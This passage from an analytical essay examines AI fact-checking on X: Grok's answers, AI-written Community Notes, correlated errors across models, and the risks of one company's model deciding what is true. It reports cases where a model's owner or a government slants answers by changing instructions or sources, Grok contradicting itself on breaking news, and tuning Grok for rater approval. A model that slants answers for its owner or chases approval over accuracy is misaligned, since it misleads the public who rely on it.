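False alarms matter most when a model sends corrections that nobody requested, because most posts are not false. Suppose a model reads 1,000,000 posts, of which 2% are false, and corrects every post it judges to be false. Suppose it judges 75% of the false posts and 3% of the others to be false. It would correct 15,000 of the 20,000 false posts, but it would also wrongly correct 29,400 of the other 980,000. About two thirds of its corrections would be wrong, even though it had judged nearly 97% of all the posts correctly.

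The share of the model's corrections that are right is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of posts that are false, s is the share of false posts the model flags, and f is the share of other posts it flags. The table gives this share for different assumed rates.

| Posts that are false | False posts flagged | Other posts flagged | Right corrections | Wrong corrections | Share of corrections that are right |
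|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 75% | 3% | 15,000 | 29,400 | 34% |
| 2% | 100% | 3% | 20,000 | 29,400 | 40% |
| 2% | 75% | 0.17% | 15,000 | 1,666 | 90% |
| 2% | 40% | 0.1% | 8,000 | 980 | 89% |
| 0.5% | 75% | 3% | 3,750 | 29,850 | 11% |
| 30% | 75% | 3% | 225,000 | 21,000 | 91% |

Catching every false post would barely help, because the wrong corrections come from the 98% of posts that are not false. The model would have to flag fewer than about one in 600 of those posts for nine in ten of its corrections to be right. A model that missed most falsehoods but rarely raised a false alarm would do almost as well, so a system that sends unsolicited messages should send nothing when in doubt. The last row represents posts that users have asked the model to check. People presumably ask about posts they find suspicious, so more of those posts will be false, and the original model is acceptable without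 improvement.

None of these audits measured how often models wrongly flag ordinary posts. In tests, the false alarm rates for true claims and headlines are far above 0.17%, but those items are harder to judge than most of what people post. A model should easily recognize that a birthday photograph needs no correction, for example. But its errors will not be spread evenly. A single mistake about a major news event could produce thousands of wrong corrections within an hour, even if the model's average error rate had been low.

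A person could review the flags before anything appears, but in the original example they would have to read 44,400 flags per million posts and reject most of them. A developer could also limit the model to claims that match an existing fact-check, where the evidence for its reliability is strongest. Those matches can still be wrong, as when Meta's systems labelled authentic pictures of the Kyiv fire as false.

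## Fact-checks and notes by models on X

Since early 2025, models on X have publicly answered questions chosen by users, whereas in an audit the auditors choose the questions. X has two of the five forms of deployment, Grok's fact-checks on request and Community Notes drafted by AI programs. Much of the evidence on how either form works outside the laboratory comes from X.

### Who asks Grok, and who sees the answer

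In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) gathered 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users made between February and September 2025 to Grok or Perplexity, another company's chatbot that replies under posts. These requests made up 7.6% of all exchanges with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, reports that users still send Grok tens of thousands of requests every day.

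People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate. Earlier studies with professional fact-checkers and with panels of ordinary people found the same pattern, so it is probably not specific to the bots. But users chose which posts to question, so these ratings do not show how accurate either party's posts are in general.

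Anyone reading a thread can see Grok's answer, but few people do. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges in many languages from Grok's first three months on the site. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. A sceptical reader who asked Grok about the green roof in the Kyiv pictures would probably have informed few people besides himself.

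The same study found that Grok's median response time was under three minutes, but users who wanted a claim verified asked about it a median of six hours after the post appeared. Even with that delay, Grok was quicker than Community Notes, where the median wait for a first published note was 21 hours. For 85.7% of the posts that eventually got a published note, someone had already called on Grok.

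### How often the answers are right

Renault and colleagues compared the bots' ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The humans agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, which is a fairer benchmark for a bot than 100%. Grok's shortfall of about ten points from that benchmark was statistically significant, but 100 posts are too few to measure it precisely or to show which subjects cause the most disagreement.

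The versions of Grok available to outside developers did better than the bot on X. Their agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. Testing a developer's best model may therefore reveal little about the one it offers the public, which may have to be quicker or cheaper.

When Grok and Perplexity had both rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false, so at least one of them was badly wrong. Republicans tend to ask Grok and Democrats tend to ask Perplexity, so members of the two parties will sometimes get opposite verdicts on the same post.

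Grok can also give contradictory answers to the same question. For *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates online manipulation, examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts from the first days of the war in June 2025. One AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, had more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 answers. Before a Community Note appeared under the video, 31% of the answers said it showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied this within the same minute. Other answers placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some relied on text that was not in the video.

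We can't estimate Grok's error rate from one viral fake, and it handled another rumour much better. In more than 170 answers about whether an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, it consistently said it could not verify the claim. Fake footage of a real war may be harder to assess because accurate reporting makes it look plausible. When users asked about a different AI-generated video showing buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok cited genuine news reports of the strikes as evidence that the footage was real.

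Grok's answers about the airport video improved once people had checked it and added the Community Note. Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, starting about a minute after the first known screenshot of the note. A few answers still called the video real. Grok has continued to make mistakes about breaking news, and Mantzarlis lists false statements about the Bondi Beach attack, the killing of Alex Pretti and American strikes on Iran. He advises against relying on a single answer about a fast-moving story, though he thinks Grok may be right more often than wrong overall.

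Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when told it came from Grok, which did not happen with Perplexity. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that ChatGPT became less persuasive only after they told people it was on the other side, whereas Grok's name alone split the parties. An honest label may therefore reduce a model's influence if the public already associates its owner with a party.

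### How Community Notes works

On X, volunteers called contributors write and rate notes. They rate each note "Helpful" (counted as 1), "Somewhat Helpful" (0.5) or "Not Helpful" (0), and an algorithm uses the ratings to determine whether everyone will see the note.

If the algorithm simply averaged the ratings, the larger political camp could publish whatever it liked. The bridging algorithm looks instead for approval from people who usually disagree. In its basic form, it fits this formula to all the ratings at once:

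predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and iᵤ is how generous the rater is. The rater's factor, fᵤ, describes their viewpoint. The algorithm estimates it from past ratings, without data on anyone's politics, but in practice negative factors correspond to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters. The note's factor, fₙ, measures how much its ratings depend on the rater's viewpoint. The note's helpfulness score, iₙ, is the approval that remains after accounting for generous raters and political slant. X publishes the note if this score is high enough.

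Suppose every left-leaning rater has a factor of −1 and every right-leaning rater a factor of +1, and ignore μ and iᵤ. Sixteen people on the left rate note A helpful and four on the right rate it unhelpful, so 80% of raters approve. The formula gives iₙ − fₙ = 1 for the left and iₙ + fₙ = 0 for the right, so the helpfulness score, iₙ, is 0.5. Seven of ten raters on each side rate note B helpful. Only 70% of raters approve, but approval does not depend on viewpoint, so note B scores 0.7, higher than note A.

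X effectively needs at least ten ratings before it publishes a note and at least five before it marks one as not helpful. Most notes reach neither outcome. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the American think tank R Street, Purnell (2026) explains that some of these notes have too few ratings and that a separate filter holds back others because their support comes mainly from one side.

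Because the algorithm selects notes for agreement rather than truth, it could publish an error that both camps believe and withhold a correct note that one camp dislikes. Research on notes from before AI writers joined is reassuring, though. In one study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, 97% were entirely accurate, and in another study, reposts of misleading posts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

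### Where AI writers enter

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes but not rate them, as Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, so they are describing their own product, but X publishes the notes and ratings for others to check.

A new program must first write 50 trial notes. At least 95% of them must have working links, at least 98% must pass a test for abuse, and a model must predict that people will find enough of them helpful. After that, the program's daily limit depends on its hit rate. This is the number of its notes that X published minus the number that raters found unhelpful, all divided by the number it wrote. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day and a rate of 20% allows 500, so writing many poor notes lowers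 a program's limit.

X supplies the programs with posts that users have flagged. Users can flag a post by requesting a note, but X also counts signs of doubt, such as asking Grok whether the post is true. A question to Grok can therefore help bring a post to a note writer's attention even if hardly anyone reads the answer.

The largest AI writer is SpaceXAI's own Community Writer. It drafts notes with two versions of Grok, discards those that other models predict will fail, and deletes notes that get poor early ratings. SpaceXAI trained one of the Grok versions on data about which notes people had found helpful. Tuning a model for approval in this way can make it less accurate, as Hackenburg and colleagues found with tuning for persuasion. Winning over raters with opposing views is harder than pleasing one user, but the training would still reward a mistake that both sides found convincing.

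X is also trying a closer form of cooperation called "collaborative notes". When users flag a post, a model drafts a note, and contributors then rate it and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines these notes.

Requiring human approval does not stop every mistake from spreading, because contributors can see and screenshot a proposed note before the algorithm has determined its status. Columbia Journalism Review describes a mistaken AI draft about a video of a protest. X never published the note, but a screenshot of it spread and ended up in a senator's post.

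### Model notes and human notes on the same posts

Purnell found that X published 18.0% of the notes AI programs wrote between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9% of the notes people wrote. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the programs could write only about posts that users had flagged, while people can write about any post, including obscure ones that few raters will see.

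Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a fairer comparison. From November 2025 to January 2026, they ran their own AI note writer on X. A version of Grok searched for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether each post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The program skipped 29.0% of the posts it retrieved because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and another 6.9% because it had too little evidence. It submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on some of the same posts, and the two sets together received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors.

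X published 18.02% of the human notes and 13.07% of the model's. The human rate is about double what Purnell found for human notes in general, which suggests that much of the AI programs' apparent lead came from the posts they were given.

Raters nevertheless scored the model's notes higher. Politically neutral raters, for example, found the average model note helpful 89.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the average human note. The algorithm marked 1.12% of the model's notes and 4.13% of the human notes as not helpful.

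Timing seems to be the main reason fewer model notes appeared. X showed a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note immediately. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the model's. Earlier notes have more time to collect ratings, and the median human note had 51 ratings, while the median model note had 22.

A note with few ratings gets a lower score, even if those ratings are good. When the algorithm fits its formula, it applies a penalty that pulls every helpfulness score towards zero, and a note needs many ratings to outweigh it. In a simplified version, a note that would score m without the penalty scores m × n / (n + k), where n is the number of ratings and k is the strength of the penalty. If m is 0.40 and k is 10, both invented figures, a note with 51 ratings scores 0.33 and an equally good note with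 22 ratings scores 0.28. If X published notes above 0.30, only the note with 51 ratings would appear.

Li and Bakker used two analyses to get around this problem. The main one ignored whether notes were published and compared the individual ratings, allowing for some raters being more generous than others. Among raters in the political centre, the model's notes scored 0.104 higher than the human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. The other analysis applied X's algorithm only to ratings from contributors who had rated every note on a post, so that each note on a post had the same raters and the same number of ratings. The model's notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. Restricting the raters left so few ratings per note that only about 2% of either set would have qualified for publication, too few to compare.

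Another check also suggests that timing matters. When the model and a person wrote about the same post within an hour of each other, X published 21.6% of the model's notes and 22.8% of the human ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison included only 190 model notes, so it could have missed a moderate gap.

The model's advantage in quality was small. When the same person rated a model note and a human note on the same post, 71.0% of the comparisons were ties, and the model's note won 54.4% of the rest. When Li and Bakker compared the notes' official scores and gave each post equal weight, the model's note won 46.4% of the time. The safest conclusion is that the model's notes were about as good as the volunteers', which is still a strong result because the model could write far more of them.

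The results by subject are less encouraging for countering influence operations. The model's advantage was largest on health and conspiracy theories, smaller on wars and other international conflicts, and too small to distinguish from zero on AI-generated content. The rooftop pictures from Kyiv fell into both of the weaker categories. Li and Bakker suggest giving the program tools to search for images and detect AI watermarks, which would have helped in that case.

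Raters also complained more often that the model's notes were unnecessary. Among ratings that were not fully positive, they gave this reason in 36.6% of those for model notes and 25.7% of those for human notes. The model had often taken a joke or an opinion literally. Because people rate the notes before readers see them, these false alarms mostly waste volunteers' time instead of misleading readers. R Street counted 277,282 ratings in which volunteers marked an AI note as unnecessary and estimated that these ratings had taken about 6,900 hours.

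### Appeal across viewpoints

Li and Bakker conclude that raters across the political spectrum preferred the model's notes. Their main statistical model gives a less tidy picture, because it lets the advantage vary with the rater's factor, f:

model's advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

The table gives the result for five raters. Li and Bakker use X's cutoffs, which count anyone below −0.15 as left-leaning and anyone above 0.15 as right-leaning.

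| Rater's factor | Model's advantage on the 0–1 rating scale |
|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | −0.17 |

Moderately left-leaning raters thus preferred the model's notes about as much as centrists did. On the right, this preference was almost gone at 0.5, and raters beyond about 0.55 preferred the human notes. On the left, this reversal happened only at about −1.0.

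The exact crossing point is uncertain. Li and Bakker fitted two alternative versions of the model as checks, and solving those equations gives lower values, about 0.38 and 0.42. A quadratic curve also has a fixed shape, so its values for the most partisan raters may partly reflect the choice of formula. But the basic pattern does not depend on the curve. When Li and Bakker instead divided raters into three groups, the advantage was 0.095 on the left, 0.098 in the centre and only 0.012 on the right.

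Simple averages are more favorable to the model. Right-leaning raters found the average model note helpful 73.1% of the time, compared with 67.5% for human notes. The claim that the model's notes appeal to people across viewpoints therefore holds for broad groups but probably not for people firmly on the right, who had little or no preference for them over notes by human volunteers.

Strong Republicans received the most Russian posts before the 2016 election. If they respond as these raters did, a model's notes have no particular advantage with some of the people an influence operation is most likely to reach. But contributors who volunteer to rate notes may not be typical of strong Republicans.

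### Whether models displace human contributors

AI's share of published notes grew from almost nothing to more than half within a year. The figures in the table are not strictly comparable, because some cover all AI writers and others cover only the largest. Indicator, a publication about digital deception that Mantzarlis writes for, has followed the change most closely.

| Period | Writers counted | Share of published notes | Source |
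|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Eight AI accounts | 5–10% | Columbia Journalism Review |
| December 2025 | All AI writers | 11% | Indicator |
| Early January 2026 | All AI writers | About 18% | Indicator |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% | Indicator |
| 2–29 June 2026 | SpaceXAI's Community Writer alone | 52% | Miller and colleagues |

The true share for June must be somewhat higher, since other AI programs were also writing notes and the figure leaves out collaborative notes. Production was already concentrated before AI arrived, with the top 1% of authors writing almost a third of the published notes in 2024, according to Indicator. Those authors were separate people, whereas one company now writes about half of the notes.

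People may still be writing notes even as AI's share grows. Miller and colleagues argue that AI notes add to human ones, because 42% of the posts with a published note had only AI notes and 30% had only human notes. They infer that contributors saw the AI notes on the 42% and felt no need to write another, but that would also happen if AI notes were displacing human ones. When the Community Writer and another contributor both wrote about a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, so some people may have given up notes they would otherwise have written.

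X published 86.0% more notes a day in September 2026 than in September 2025, just before AI writers joined. If the Community Writer's share was still 52%, all other writers published about 89 notes for every 100 that people had published before (0.48 × 186). Some of those 89 came from other AI programs, so human output would have fallen by at least a tenth. Because the total still rose so much, most of the AI notes added to it rather than replacing human notes.

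AI writers may not have caused even that fall. R Street found that people wrote between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, with no sign that AI was displacing them, but its data end before AI wrote half of published notes. Participation had also begun to decline before AI writers existed, and some researchers suspect that Grok's public fact-checks were the reason.

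Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch on X in March 2025 to predict Community Notes activity without it. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings were all lower than predicted. Renault and colleagues also observed a substantial drop in proposed notes and speculate that people use the bots instead of Community Notes, but they say their data do not show that the bots caused the drop.

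Grok arrived everywhere on X at about the same time, so no part of the site could serve as a control group. Any other change that spring would look like an effect of Grok. The three months used for the prediction also included Donald Trump's return to the presidency, when political arguments on X may have been unusually intense, and some decline afterwards would have been natural. Japan also does not fit the explanation well. Indicator reports that the average number of people writing notes in Japanese grew by 8% in 2025, while the number of active authors worldwide fell by 8.4%.

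Bobek and colleagues found no sign that Grok displaces notes on individual posts. Among posts that users had asked Grok about, those with more requests were about as likely to receive a published note as those with fewer, after adjusting for the post's popularity and subject. But this comparison would not detect contributors who stopped writing notes altogether because Grok seemed to make them pointless. Bobek and colleagues say they cannot determine whether Grok affects human corrections.

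Losing human writers could also make the models worse. Grok's answers about the airport video improved because somebody had written a note, and AI writers often cite news agencies and fact-checkers. Some human writers also rely on models, and 2.6% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's sample cited Grok. If a note relies on Grok's answer and Grok then cites the note, two apparently independent checks rest on the same evidence.

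A shortage of raters would be harder to fix than a shortage of writers. In June 2026, 54% of the notes awaiting a verdict had fewer than ten ratings and so had almost no chance of appearing. AI programs can draft more notes than volunteers will read. Models could also rate the notes, which would clear the backlog, but people would then no longer decide which notes appear.

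## Arguments about one company's model deciding what is true

On X, volunteers still choose which notes appear, although one company's program now writes about half of the notes that do. In a private chat, nobody reviews the model's answers before the reader sees them. Critics have four objections to epistemic centralization, in which many people's judgments depend on one system or its owner. First, everyone who relied on the model would share its mistakes. Second, its owner or a government could manipulate its answers. Third, people and institutions might lose the ability to check things for themselves. Fourth, even a model that was always right might have no right to settle public disputes. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes but gives people more reason to stop checking.

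### The philosophical case in favour

Thwaites and Watkins (2023), in *The Future of Fact-Checking*, defend automated fact-checking by asking what is wrong with misinformation. Physical harm cannot be the whole answer, because true claims can cause it too. The injuries at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 would have been just as bad if somebody really had rigged the election.

They identify two other harms. First, false beliefs stop people from acting on their own values. In their example, a father stops using seat belts because he wants to protect his children and has read that seat belts are dangerous for them. Second, falsehoods help powerful people exploit those who trust them. Donald Trump's supporters gave over $250 million to fight election theft that had not happened. A checker that worked within seconds could reduce both harms.

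If misinformation is bad partly because it lets the powerful exploit people, then a checker that lets its owner do the same is a poor remedy, even if it is accurate today.

### Shared error

Someone who doubts one fact-checker can ask others, which helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose that three checkers are each right 80% of the time and that their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

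0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three checkers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five checkers, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. If the checkers all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time no matter how many there are.

Real checkers fall somewhere in between. In a simple model, all the checkers give one shared answer with probability c and answer independently the rest of the time. The correlation between any two checkers' errors is then c, and a majority of three is right with probability 0.8c + 0.896(1 − c). The table includes 0.39 and 0.56, two correlations that researchers have measured between language models.

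| Correlation between errors | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right | Three agree: chance they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 94.2% | 1.5% |
| 0.39 | 85.9% | 88.7% | 11.7% |
| 0.56 | 84.2% | 86.3% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 20.0% |

The main danger is that a reader who gets the same answer from three chatbots may feel almost certain of it, even though at a correlation of 0.56 that answer is wrong about one time in seven (last column).

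The figure of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. A majority vote of independent models with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. A standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), converts n votes with average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent votes, which for the nine models was 2.2. Panels of people were equivalent to about twice as many independent votes, but that estimate drew answers at random from a pool, so it could not detect groups of people who tend to make the same mistakes. The "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and many items were ambiguous. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models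 were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

Newer models are more accurate but not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. The models were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three votes were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. In Kohli's test, the most closely correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

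Neither task was fact-checking, but evidence from closer to fact-checking supports the same conclusion. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash agree on wrong statements more often than chance would predict. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave small open models 300 real claims with the evidence attached. When judges from two model families were both wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict in 115 of 124 cases, though many of these may have been failures to decide. Having a model from another family audit the findings did not make the results more reliable.

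Before chatbots became fact-checkers, researchers already worried about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same model. Much of their work concerns hiring. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of those rejected may have been unsuitable, but others could have been rejected because most of the models made the same mistake. Chatbots could likewise share a mistake about a witness's true but implausible-sounding story, in which case asking a second one would not help.

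Some results are more encouraging. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models were unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 science questions. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) found that letting models from three families discuss a problem reduced their collective error more than averaging their separate answers did. People share errors too, as when fifty newspapers print the same mistaken agency report. A company can correct a model's repeated mistake everywhere at once, whereas fifty editors each have to correct their own.

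Good sources seem to help more than extra models. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) altered a number or a name in claims and asked three small models to judge them. Without sources, all three models accepted the same false claim 3 times as often as independent errors would predict when a number was altered, and 18 times as often when a name was altered. With a trusted reference text, the three never all accepted the same false claim. But this requires that someone has already written such a text. In a data void, several models that search the web will probably find the same bad page, which would make their errors more alike.

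### Owners and governments

Whoever controls a model can change its answers for everyone by rewriting a few lines of its standing instructions, and there are documented cases of this. A newspaper owner who wants to slant the news needs the cooperation of editors and reporters, who can resign or tell others. Asmolov (2026) argues in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* that AI fact-checking concentrates the power to define what is credible in opaque systems whose answers people often take to be neutral. When crowds check facts, at least the arguments are visible.

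Governments can influence what a model says through its training data, the law or a developer that depends on them. Asmolov cites journalists' tests in which the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT heavily censored questions about the war in Ukraine and about Chinese politics, while Chinese models restricted discussion of Russian politics.

The best reply is that owners do not fully control their models' answers. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, tested the AI search tool on Truth Social, Trump's social network, soon after its launch. *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* describes her finding that the tool cited almost only right-wing outlets but still answered that the 2020 election had not been stolen, because it relied on Fox News articles that acknowledged this. This is only partly reassuring, since the owner can also notice an unwelcome answer and change the tool's sources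 or instructions.

### Skill and institutions

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people who never hear a true belief challenged will hold it without understanding why it is true. Thwaites and Watkins apply this to automated checkers. They imagine a woman, Naomi, who believes that a vaccine is safe only because a checker would have flagged the claim if it were false. When a protester tells her that the vaccine contains deadly chemicals, she has no answer and may abandon a true belief. Her trust in the checker was rational, and such trust will become more rational as checkers improve.

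Thwaites and Watkins suggest checking only high-stakes claims, so that people can't infer that unflagged claims are true. This would not help with chatbots, which people can ask about anything. Their other suggestion, to show the evidence behind each verdict, is more useful. Costello and colleagues' experiments suggest that evidence is mostly what persuades people anyway, and showing it would give Naomi something to tell the protester.

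A model could also give people questions instead of a verdict. *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* describes how the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es did this after the 2024 Valencia floods, when a rumour spread that deaths in a car park were being hidden. In its "argument-check", the organisation asked how the claim could be true. A reader might then wonder how many people would have had to keep the secret. This method would suit the first hours after an event, when an honest verdict is often impossible. It also fits the view of the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris, who argues that some content moderation worsens threats to knowledge and prefers moderation that strengthens people's own ability to judge.

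The loss of institutions is harder to answer, because a fact-checking organisation that closes rarely reopens, whereas people can relearn how to check a claim. Funding cuts explain much of the decline so far. A company that relies on fact-checkers' articles could pay for them, which would preserve the work but also make the fact-checkers dependent on the company.

### Correct verdicts and legitimate authority

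Some critics would object even if the model were never wrong, nobody interfered with it, and people stayed as careful as before, because nobody chose the company to settle public disputes and the people it contradicts cannot remove it. People with unpopular beliefs may be owed a hearing even if they are mistaken, just as a guilty defendant is owed a fair trial.

Williams (2026) makes a version of this argument in *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*. He warns that if algorithms promote reliable information and nobody represents the people who doubt it, the doubters may conclude that the whole system is rigged against them and then express their convictions less peacefully. He also holds that in politics nobody is generally more likely to be right than anybody else. That is hard to accept for a question such as what hit a cathedral roof, where someone who has examined the wreckage knows more. But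 his point about giving doubters a fair hearing does not depend on that claim.

One reply is that a model's answer is only an opinion. The R Street Institute's *Fact Checking in the Age of AI* compares such answers to a newspaper's editorial page and argues that the US Constitution protects them as speech. This reply is persuasive for a private chat, where the user asked for the answer and can disbelieve it. It is less persuasive when a platform attaches one model's verdict to every post, and hardly persuasive at all when the verdict determines how many people see the post. At that point the company may still have a legal right to speak, but it is also exercising power over other people's speech, which gives those people a stronger claim to a say in how it does so.

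### Williams's circle

Williams's central argument is that a company cannot easily know whether its model works. To know that the claims the model flags are misinformation, the company must know that the process that selected them is reliable, which it cannot know without already knowing that the claims are misinformation. This reasoning is circular unless the company can establish one or the other independently.

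Williams thinks relying on experts does not solve this, because they agree mostly about easy questions. He cites the philosopher Peter Vickers, who lists 30 scientific facts that will almost certainly last, such as that the Sun is a star. Few political disputes depend on facts like these. On harder questions, somebody has to decide which experts to rely on, and that can be as difficult as answering the question itself.

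The argument comes from Mill, who wrote that anyone who silences an opinion assumes their own infallibility. Since anyone can be wrong, Mill thought that even our best-supported beliefs rest only on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". In open debate, a minority that is right can convert the majority, and one that is wrong at least makes the majority find better reasons. Williams applies the same scepticism to debate itself. People will believe that free speech has worked even when a persuasive minority has converted them to a falsehood or a mistaken majority has used debate to find better excuses.

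He therefore wants people to trust the contest rather than any one participant. Many human intermediaries, including journalists, podcasters and campaign groups, stand between experts and the public. They know their own audiences, so they can find out why a false claim appeals to them and answer it in terms they accept. They also criticise one another. AI can take part, but only as one more fallible intermediary.

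Williams admits that dishonest intermediaries can copy whatever honest ones do to win trust. Influence operations already do this with invented reporters and fake fact-checking sites. He thinks there is usually no neutral way to tell honest intermediaries from dishonest ones, and that pretending to have one is worse. He gives up too early, because Anthropic linked the LKM sites to one another without having to decide which of their stories were true.

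The circularity problem applies to human fact-checkers as much as to automated ones, since we can know that PolitiFact is reliable only by knowing that its verdicts are right. Renault and colleagues found that human fact-checkers often disagree with one another. *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* describes a study of European fact-checkers, which found that their correction practices depended more on each organisation's culture than on shared rules, and that nobody systematically supervised them. Williams would accept much of this, since he does not think any human intermediary is trustworthy in isolation. His argument therefore supports having many checkers instead of one, but does little to show that they must be human.

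Checking the model is also less circular than it looks, because the company needs independent access to the truth only in some cases. Anyone with an ordinary photograph of the Kyiv cathedral could establish that its roof was brown. Williams objects that engineers can test only a very small sample of a model's decisions, but the proportion tested hardly matters. If auditors check 300 verdicts chosen at random and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, whether the model has given a million verdicts or a billion. At an error rate of 1%, they would find no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

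Auditors can't settle every claim in the sample, and those they can settle will tend to be older and easier than the claims people most need help with. The circularity therefore remains a serious problem for breaking news and for disputes in which all the evidence comes from interested parties.

Williams objects mainly to algorithms that remove or hide posts, not to counterspeech, and he thinks replies often work better. A labelled reply from a model adds to the debate he values. His argument applies mainly if the model's replies become so dominant that people stop listening to anyone else.

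### A separate truth for each camp

Having many fact-checkers does not help if each group listens only to its own. Asmolov describes how each side in the Russia–Ukraine and Israel–Gaza wars has its own fact-checkers. Fact-checkers associated with the Iranian government pointed to AI-altered photographs of protests and claimed that the protests themselves were staged.

He expects national AI models to deepen these divisions. Governments increasingly want "epistemic sovereignty", meaning authority over what counts as knowledge in their country. Russia has begun drafting a law to ban Western models such as ChatGPT and Claude. If each state builds its own model and its official fact-checkers use it, the models may produce incompatible accounts of the same event. Citizens would then have even less common ground to argue from.

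Private owners can create similar divisions. Elon Musk, who considers Wikipedia politically biased, launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, as a rival. DiResta reports that an early analysis by Hal Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis found that 85.3% of Grokipedia's pages on controversial subjects cited sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, compared with 53% of Wikipedia's own. For sources that Wikipedia has blacklisted, the figures were nearly 22% and 2.0%. Wikipedia's editors made those judgments about sources, so a supporter of Grokipedia could reply that the analysis assumes what is in dispute, which is the circle Williams describes. But some of the citations are hard to defend by any standard, such as Grokipedia's 42 citations of the white nationalist forum Stormfront.

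The R Street Institute sees competition as the solution. It argues that if a model is slanted, users will notice, share screenshots and switch to a competitor. It concedes that some people will choose a model that reflects their own worldview, but does not think governments can or should prevent this.

Competition probably punishes bias that users dislike, but it may reward bias that they like. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people rated the model that misled them more highly than the one that corrected them. Most liberals and conservatives in He and colleagues' study chose the chatbot that shared their politics, and Republicans and Democrats on X already tend to consult different bots.

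Centralization and fragmentation can also occur together. Models may agree on wrong answers about obscure events, which readers know least about, because the models were trained on similar text and find the same pages. They may also give conflicting, partisan answers about the famous controversies readers care about most, because their owners chose different instructions and sources.

Asmolov proposes that models stop judging what is true and instead present competing interpretations, along with the assumptions behind them. He denies that this makes all claims equally valid. The approach could work well for a dispute about who is to blame for a war. For the monastery fire, it could make Moscow's denial look like one of two respectable perspectives, which is what a propagandist with weak evidence would want. It also would not necessarily make a model harder for a government to capture, since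 the government could decide which perspectives the model presents.

### Possible remedies

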